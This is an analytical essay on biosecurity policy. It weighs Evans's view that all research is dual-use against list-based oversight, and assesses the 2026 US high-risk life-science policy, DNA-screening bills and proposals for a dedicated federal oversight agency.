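Evans's claim extends beyond obvious candidates for review, such as H5N1, to the rest of science. The 2022 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* urges policymakers to accept that all research is inherently dual-use. Evans takes this as a reason to build attention to security into every project rather than define a smaller category for review.

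Evans thinks the current idea of "research security" is an obstacle because it aims to separate good actors from bad ones. The drug researchers whose AI model generated thousands of toxic molecules were good actors, but their good intentions did not alert them to the danger.

Evans also asks whose security the policies protect. In the 2022 slides for the NSABB, Evans predicted that harms from research would probably fall hardest on communities that are already disenfranchised. The slides give no example, but the H5N1 dispute provides one. Withholding the details might have made an attack less likely, but it might also have kept health officials in countries where the virus was common from getting information that could help them prepare for an outbreak. The NSABB's majority took this seriously and feared that other countries would see the United States as holding back useful findings. Osterholm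 doubted the benefit was real. Experts from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that the data would not fundamentally change surveillance in affected countries without major new resources.

The philosopher Nicholas G. Evans took the question further in *Boundaries for Biosecurity*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2017 as a reply to the first essay. Supporters of the H5N1 experiments had defended them by pointing to the lives they might save. Nicholas Evans agrees that security is about protecting things of value, including lives, but he thinks that if saving lives counts as security, then so does the choice of which lives science tries to save. He notes that Americans lose as many years of life to suicide or migraines as to HIV/AIDS, yet research funding for these conditions differs by more than a hundredfold. Many of the world's poor have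 no access to modern biotechnology. In his view, societies always restrict life-saving science in some way, but the question of whose lives the remaining research saves goes unspoken.

Nicholas Evans does not want to abandon flu research. His argument is most useful for checking claims about benefits, because a committee that counts the lives a vaccine might save should also ask who would get the vaccine. It helps less in deciding whether to publish a dangerous paper, because underfunding migraine research may be unjust but has no bearing on whether someone could misuse an H5N1 study. Defining security to cover every preventable death would also make security policy hard to distinguish from health policy.

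Calling all research dual-use creates a practical problem, because the label then doesn't help reviewers distinguish between projects. Reviewing 10,000 projects for one hour each takes as much time as reviewing 250 for 40 hours each. If most of the danger is in those 250, reviewing all 10,000 is a worse use of that time.

Evans answers that a general policy on dual-use research should complement the DURC policy, not replace it. Specialists would continue to review the known dangers, while scientists and institutions looked for new ones elsewhere. This addresses the objection that Evans would give up on priorities, but it leaves open where people under the general policy should look first. In the 2017 paper, Evans quotes six scientific and university associations, which commented that the greatest potential problem with oversight was the ambiguity in deciding what is "of concern." Evans takes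 this as a reason to debate the question openly, but it is also a good reason for officials to prefer lists, which are much less ambiguous.

### Does misuse take more than a paper?

Much of Evans's case depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pass on by working together. In the 2016 essay, Evans wrote that scientists who wanted to misuse a finding would need much more than the published article, including training, resources and tacit knowledge. If so, cutting a paragraph from a paper may achieve little, and officials would do better to watch for the combination of skills, equipment and intent that makes a finding dangerous.

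The H5N1 dispute did not settle whether this is true. The NSABB noted that both teams had used well-known techniques, which suggests that many virologists already had the skills. Osterholm complained that the board heard no unbiased review of whether people without great expertise or resources could copy the work. Some methods also depend on tacit knowledge more than others. Nicholas Evans and colleagues imagine a laboratory that discovers an easy way to make a pathogen as deadly and contagious as smallpox. Publishing that method could be catastrophic because using it would take so little skill.

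Technology may be lowering the barrier too. In its 2026 briefing paper, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that automated laboratories and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, are reducing the need for hands-on experiments and access to a facility. It listed AI separately as a source of novel threats, and gave no measurements for either claim. If the Federation is right about cloud laboratories, Evans's 2016 argument becomes weaker, because people who can buy skilled work need less skill of their own and written instructions become more useful. But cloud laboratories can also check what their customers order, and controlling a service instead of a piece of knowledge would be closer to what Evans wants.

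*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial of whether AI can make up for a lack of laboratory skill. Among 153 novices working in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This gives some support to the view that good advice cannot replace practice. However, a trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and its results may not apply to trained biologists or to customers of a cloud laboratory.

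AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the AI company Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers non-novel weapons. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the trial's result to current models, although it is the company's judgment rather than a measurement of what novices can do in the lab with the model's help.

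## What should replace the lists, and does the 2026 US policy do it?

Evans would keep special rules for known dangers. Deciding what to do about the rest of biology is harder, and Evans's answer has changed. The early proposals were about relationships between scientists and security officials, but by 2026 Evans was helping to design a federal agency.

### Networks, training and documented experiments

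In the 2017 paper for the National Academies committee, Evans offered six principles as an alternative to the NSABB's eight. Where people broadly agree that research is dangerous, as with certain experiments on select agents, scientists should follow established procedures. In other cases, communities rather than individuals should judge how worrying a line of research is. Evans also wanted officials to treat public arguments about security as a chance to learn what people will consent to, rather than as a crisis of trust in science.

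Evans suggested three practical steps. Scientists should work more closely with the security and intelligence agencies. The government should replace NSDD-189, the 1985 directive that keeps most fundamental research unrestricted, with a statement that scientists and the state share responsibility for working out what is dangerous. And universities should teach security as part of responsible research, because Evans thought presenting the subject as a security issue could hinder dialogue with scientists.

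The FBI already had a program of this kind in its Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate, which had spent a decade trying to become a resource for biologists as well as an enforcer. But Evans feared that a few changes in senior staff could undo the work. The NSABB had been building links between journal editors and intelligence agencies, but abandoned the effort when the H5N1 papers arrived. Networks like these are fragile, and the 2017 paper contains little about how to tell whether they improve security.

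*Embrace experimentation in biosecurity governance*, a 2020 paper in Science by Evans, Beal and 16 colleagues, took up that problem. It proposed that organizations run new forms of oversight as experiments. An organization would write down its assumptions about science and security, turn them into a hypothesis, and decide in advance how to measure success. It would then share the results, including failures and near misses. Evans and colleagues thought the FBI had skipped a step, because it collected baseline data on what scientists thought of law enforcement but set no measures at the start for judging whether its collaborative approach worked.

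Their best example is iGEM, a yearly genetic engineering competition for about 6,000 students and community-lab members. The organizers used to compare teams' DNA sequences with those of known pathogens. When they reviewed past cases, they found this method raised false alarms and missed some worrying projects, so they began screening for what a sequence does. In 2016 a team claimed to be developing a gene drive. The organizers worked with the team to establish what it had actually done, wrote one of the first policies on gene drives, and shared the lessons.

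This is good evidence that an organization can notice the limits of a list and replace it, but a competition can rewrite its rules every year much more easily than a government can. Evans and one co-author also sat on iGEM's safety and security committee, so they were partly describing their own work.

The authors accept that nobody can let a security system fail catastrophically to learn from it, so they want tests that give a signal before a catastrophe. This will be difficult because deliberate misuse of biology is so rare that a good policy and a useless one could both go decades without an incident. Experimenters would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how many planted problem cases a committee catches.

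In 2022 Evans proposed making room for such experiments through the general dual-use policy that would complement the DURC policy. Institutions could try their own methods of finding security concerns and compare the results. One of the policy's guiding principles would be that nobody yet knows which types of oversight work well for dual-use research in general.

Evans based this partly on the Visibility Initiative for Responsible Science, the project that approached more than 50 organizations and found many reluctant to share their practices. It piloted eight case studies, covering two government bodies in Denmark and the Netherlands, a US Department of Energy genome institute, two American research organizations, two publishers and iGEM. The sample was not random, since the Dutch body, the genome institute and iGEM all had ties to people who wrote the 2020 paper. The project shows how hard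 it is to get institutions to share their practices, but it did not test whether sharing them makes anyone safer. Official support can also be unreliable, as Evans found when the National Security Council stopped the training exercise on DNA-order screening three days before launch.

### From relationships to an agency

Experiences like that may help explain why Evans turned to legislation. In an April 2025 report, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose 11 members included four sitting members of Congress, unanimously called for a consolidated, dedicated government capability for overseeing biotechnology. Evans led the relevant staff work, so the report is not independent support for Evans's views, although the commissioners had to agree with it.

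The 2026 briefing paper from the Federation of American Scientists, with Evans as its contact, sets out seven requirements for this capability:

- **Assess:** (1) identify concerns before choosing a tool, (2) involve several sectors and let none dominate, and (3) cover research at every stage, whoever pays for it.
- **Innovate:** (4) have the legal power to create new tools for oversight.
- **Test:** (5) try those tools out before using them everywhere.
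- **Deploy and iterate:** (6) see solutions through to implementation and (7) update them regularly, like software.

The 2020 idea of experimentation survives in the requirements on testing and updating, but who runs the experiments has changed greatly. In 2020 they were mostly left to whichever organization wanted to try something, whereas the 2026 paper calls for an institution with statutory authority. The paper estimates, without giving a calculation, that such an agency would have had DNA-order screening running in 18 months, instead of the two decades that basic oversight has taken.

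On January 29, 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to screen orders and customers regardless of who funds the buyer. It would also create a "governance sandbox" for testing methods of oversight. The bill would not create a new government entity, but the White House would have 90 days to assess the existing system and plan improvements, and would then have to tell Congress whether such an entity was necessary.

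The screening rules would depend on a list of dangerous DNA sequences, which is consistent with Evans's view that lists suit known hazards. The bill has a fast procedure for provisional additions and requires a review of the rules at least every two years. In *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcomed the bill mainly for the 90-day assessment. At a talk described in the *Advisor* of CSPO, a science policy center at Arizona State University, Evans was "rooting for this bill" but compared DNA screening to "a fleck of pepper on a tiny slice of an ever-growing pizza pie."

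The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. A House bill on DNA screening, introduced on August 31, was also in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197*. On November 12, in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) urged sponsors to combine the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. GES Colloquium's *Sam Weiss Evans on Transforming American Biosecurity*, a notice for one of Evans's talks, describes the new agency itself as the subject of draft legislation.

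### What the 2026 policy changes

The White House had meanwhile replaced the DURC policies without waiting for Congress. The 2026 policy is dated July 20 but became public on July 28. In the text that ASPR published, officials describe "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach." The rules now apply to any microbe, biologically derived toxin or infectious material that can cause disease or certain other kinds of harm, whether or not it is on a list.

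But the government kept a list of outcomes. The seven outcomes that define "dangerous gain-of-function research" are nearly the same as the seven experiment types in the 2012 policy, from making an agent more harmful to recreating an extinct one. A footnote adds mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The 2026 policy looks more like the Fink committee's 2004 proposal than anything Evans has suggested. However, the Fink committee wanted scientists to submit these experiments for review, while the 2026 policy bans federal funding for many of them.

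The ban applies to research that seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences." Research that merely "could potentially" lead to such an outcome needs a review, which works as follows:

1. The lead scientist assesses the project before applying for federal money and attests to the answer in writing. The institution certifies it.
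2. If the project may qualify, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five people with life-science expertise analyze its risks and benefits.
3. If a funding agency is interested, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
4. A single federal review body, with experts in fields including biology, security, ethics and public health, makes a recommendation to the agency, ideally within 90 days.

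The review body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science funding for up to five years. Scientists who discover that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognize the change can also lead to penalties.

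The policy has limited power over private research. Universities with federal life-science funding must look for risky projects in all their research and report the privately funded ones annually, but the policy does not ban those projects. It only encourages companies without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility for that funding later. Officials acknowledge that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

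Purely computational research is exempt from the prohibition unless it involves a country, institution or person "of concern." The policy applies once researchers propose to make a dangerous organism they designed on a computer. The policy drops a list of microbes, but officials will keep a new list of foreign entities of concern. Evans criticizes listing suspect actors as an approach to research security.

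### The four projects under the 2026 policy

Under the 2014 rules, the university's H5N1 transmissibility project would have gone to a review committee. Now it would probably be ineligible for federal money, since it aims to make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily.

The mosquito gene drive probably remains out of scope, because a mosquito is neither a microbe nor infectious material. But a reviewer might argue that the gene drive is one of the "transmissible compositions of biological matter" in the definition. The team would at least have to consider the question and write down its answer.

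The 2026 policy now covers recreating an extinct virus, even if it was never on a list. But synthesizing an unmodified copy of a virus that still circulates does not seem to produce any of the seven outcomes, so the poliovirus synthesis that helped prompt the DURC concept might fall outside this policy as well. The policy also doesn't cover the drug company's AI model, which only predicted toxic chemicals.

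The policy handles the mousepox experiment better. Mousepox meets the new definition of an agent, and reviewers may count an "information hazard" among the consequences of research, so they could act on the worry that someone would apply the method to smallpox. Dropping the list of microbes therefore fixes a weakness, but it does much less about dangers from outside microbiology, which are the ones Evans most wants officials to look for.

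A comparison with the seven requirements shows the same pattern. The ratings below are an independent reading of the two texts, not Evans's.

| Requirement | What the 2026 policy does | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify concerns before choosing tools | Fixes seven outcomes in advance; a separate group monitors AI and biology | Mostly no |
| 2. Involve several sectors | Puts varied experts on the federal body, but requires only life-science expertise on local committees | Partly |
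| 3. Cover all stages and funders | Has little power over private companies and exempts most computational work | Mostly no |
| 4. Create new tools | Relies on funding bans, attestations and audits | No |
| 5. Test tools first | Applies across the government without a pilot | No |
| 6. See solutions through | Sets deadlines and a White House group to coordinate agencies | Partly |
| 7. Update regularly | Requires a review at least every four years | Partly |

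This is a demanding standard for a research funding policy, and officials are using other measures to fill some of the gaps. In August, NIH (2026) proposed extending its biosafety guidelines from genetically altered material to all biohazards, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. On November 5, the White House issued a DNA-screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027. But as NTI points out, that policy binds only buyers with federal life-science funding, so it leaves the same gap as the July policy.

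### Vague wording and the case for lists

Many scientists objected to the July policy's wording, including Marc Lipsitch, who favors stricter controls and had told the NSABB that lists seem bound to be incomplete. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, SEJ's excerpt from Science's coverage, he said the possibilities for implementation "range from too permissive to too restrictive." Another critic thought the government intended the policy to have a chilling effect.

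The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight but said that shutting down research in the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, called instead for investment in safe facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

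The complaint about vagueness is fair. The policy doesn't define "substantial risk," a phrase that helps separate banned research from research that can go to review. It also explains "significant negative societal consequences" partly as "substantially negative effects," which is nearly circular. One section permits potential gain-of-function research after review, while another says a plan for reducing the risks is not a plan for allowing such research. With five years of funding at stake, some scientists will probably drop harmless projects, and cautious universities may send far too many to the review body.

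This makes lists look better. A laboratory could check the 15-agent list in a minute. But officials could restore some of that clarity by publishing examples of experiments the policy does and does not cover, without limiting the policy to those examples. The Fink committee used its seven classes this way, and Lipsitch and the other signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to keep lists for the same purpose.

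The penalties may also discourage the learning that Evans wants. iGEM improved its screening by studying cases its system had missed, but a scientist who could lose funding for failing to recognize a danger has a reason not to discuss a near miss. The agency imagined in the Federation's briefing paper sets up no-fault reporting for suspicious DNA orders, but the 2026 policy has nothing similar for research.

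Supporters reply that some experiments are too dangerous to fund. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued this in a Wall Street Journal article described in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), and also argued that the entire biomedical research enterprise has to assess risks. The second argument resembles Evans's complaint that a short list lets most scientists ignore security. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

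The text includes some limits that partly address the critics' objections. It excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, allows faster reviews in emergencies, and does not prohibit the development of "essential" medical products, though it does not define "essential".

Much therefore depends on the guidance. Agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to research institutions. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on November 16, described implementation as ongoing and mentioned neither the body nor the guidance. Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their committees.

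The delay is holding up projects that NIH flagged under a June 2025 pause, which remain suspended until agencies finish the guidance and review process (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

### Would a single agency do better?

Like Evans, NTI (2025) wants a national agency, and it urged Congress to create one because the current division of responsibilities causes inefficiency and leaves gaps. According to the Congressional Research Service, no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity, and only the select agent program has enforceable legal penalties. Evans says more than nine agencies are involved in gene synthesis alone. The White House has no obvious place to send a new concern when it appears.

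Before the government adds another oversight committee, infection-prevention consultant Brenna Doran wants to know "what specific gap it fills, and who chooses who sits at the table" (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, Infection Control Today, 2026). Doran was talking about the 2026 policy, but the same questions apply to an agency.

Privately funded work on gene drives can escape security review, which is a good answer to the question about the gap. The answer about membership is weaker, because the briefing paper calls for several sectors to take part but leaves the agency's location and powers to political negotiation.

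A rival bill, the Risky Research Review Act, is more specific. It would create a board of eight specialists, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, to decide whether federal agencies may fund certain research. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* praises its rules on conflicts of interest. A Senate committee approved the bill 11 to 2 on July 30, 2025, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. The tracker kept by AIP, a physics organization, lists no action since then. The Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025) reports that the previous version never reached a Senate floor vote.

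The board would take final decisions about dangerous pathogen research away from the agencies that fund it. But it would do little about the unexpected dangers that concern Evans, because it would rule on a class of research that officials already consider risky.

It is also uncertain how much of the delay comes from fragmentation. The White House led the November DNA-screening policy and still issued it 15 months after the deadline in the president's executive order. Evans could reply that a permanent agency would have dedicated staff. But the Federation's estimate of 18 months for DNA screening still looks optimistic, because an agency would have to negotiate with industry and survive changes of administration.

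A single agency might also come to notice only the problems it is good at solving, whereas several agencies with different tools may notice different problems. The requirement to identify concerns before choosing tools is meant to prevent this, but the agency would have to follow it for decades, including during crises.

Evans acknowledges that reform needs more political will and lower transition costs. The briefing paper describes its seven requirements as functions rather than a blueprint, so a strong coordinating office with authority over existing agencies might meet many of them at a lower cost than a new agency. The 90-day assessment in the Cotton-Klobuchar bill would be a cheap way to compare the two before Congress commits to a new agency.
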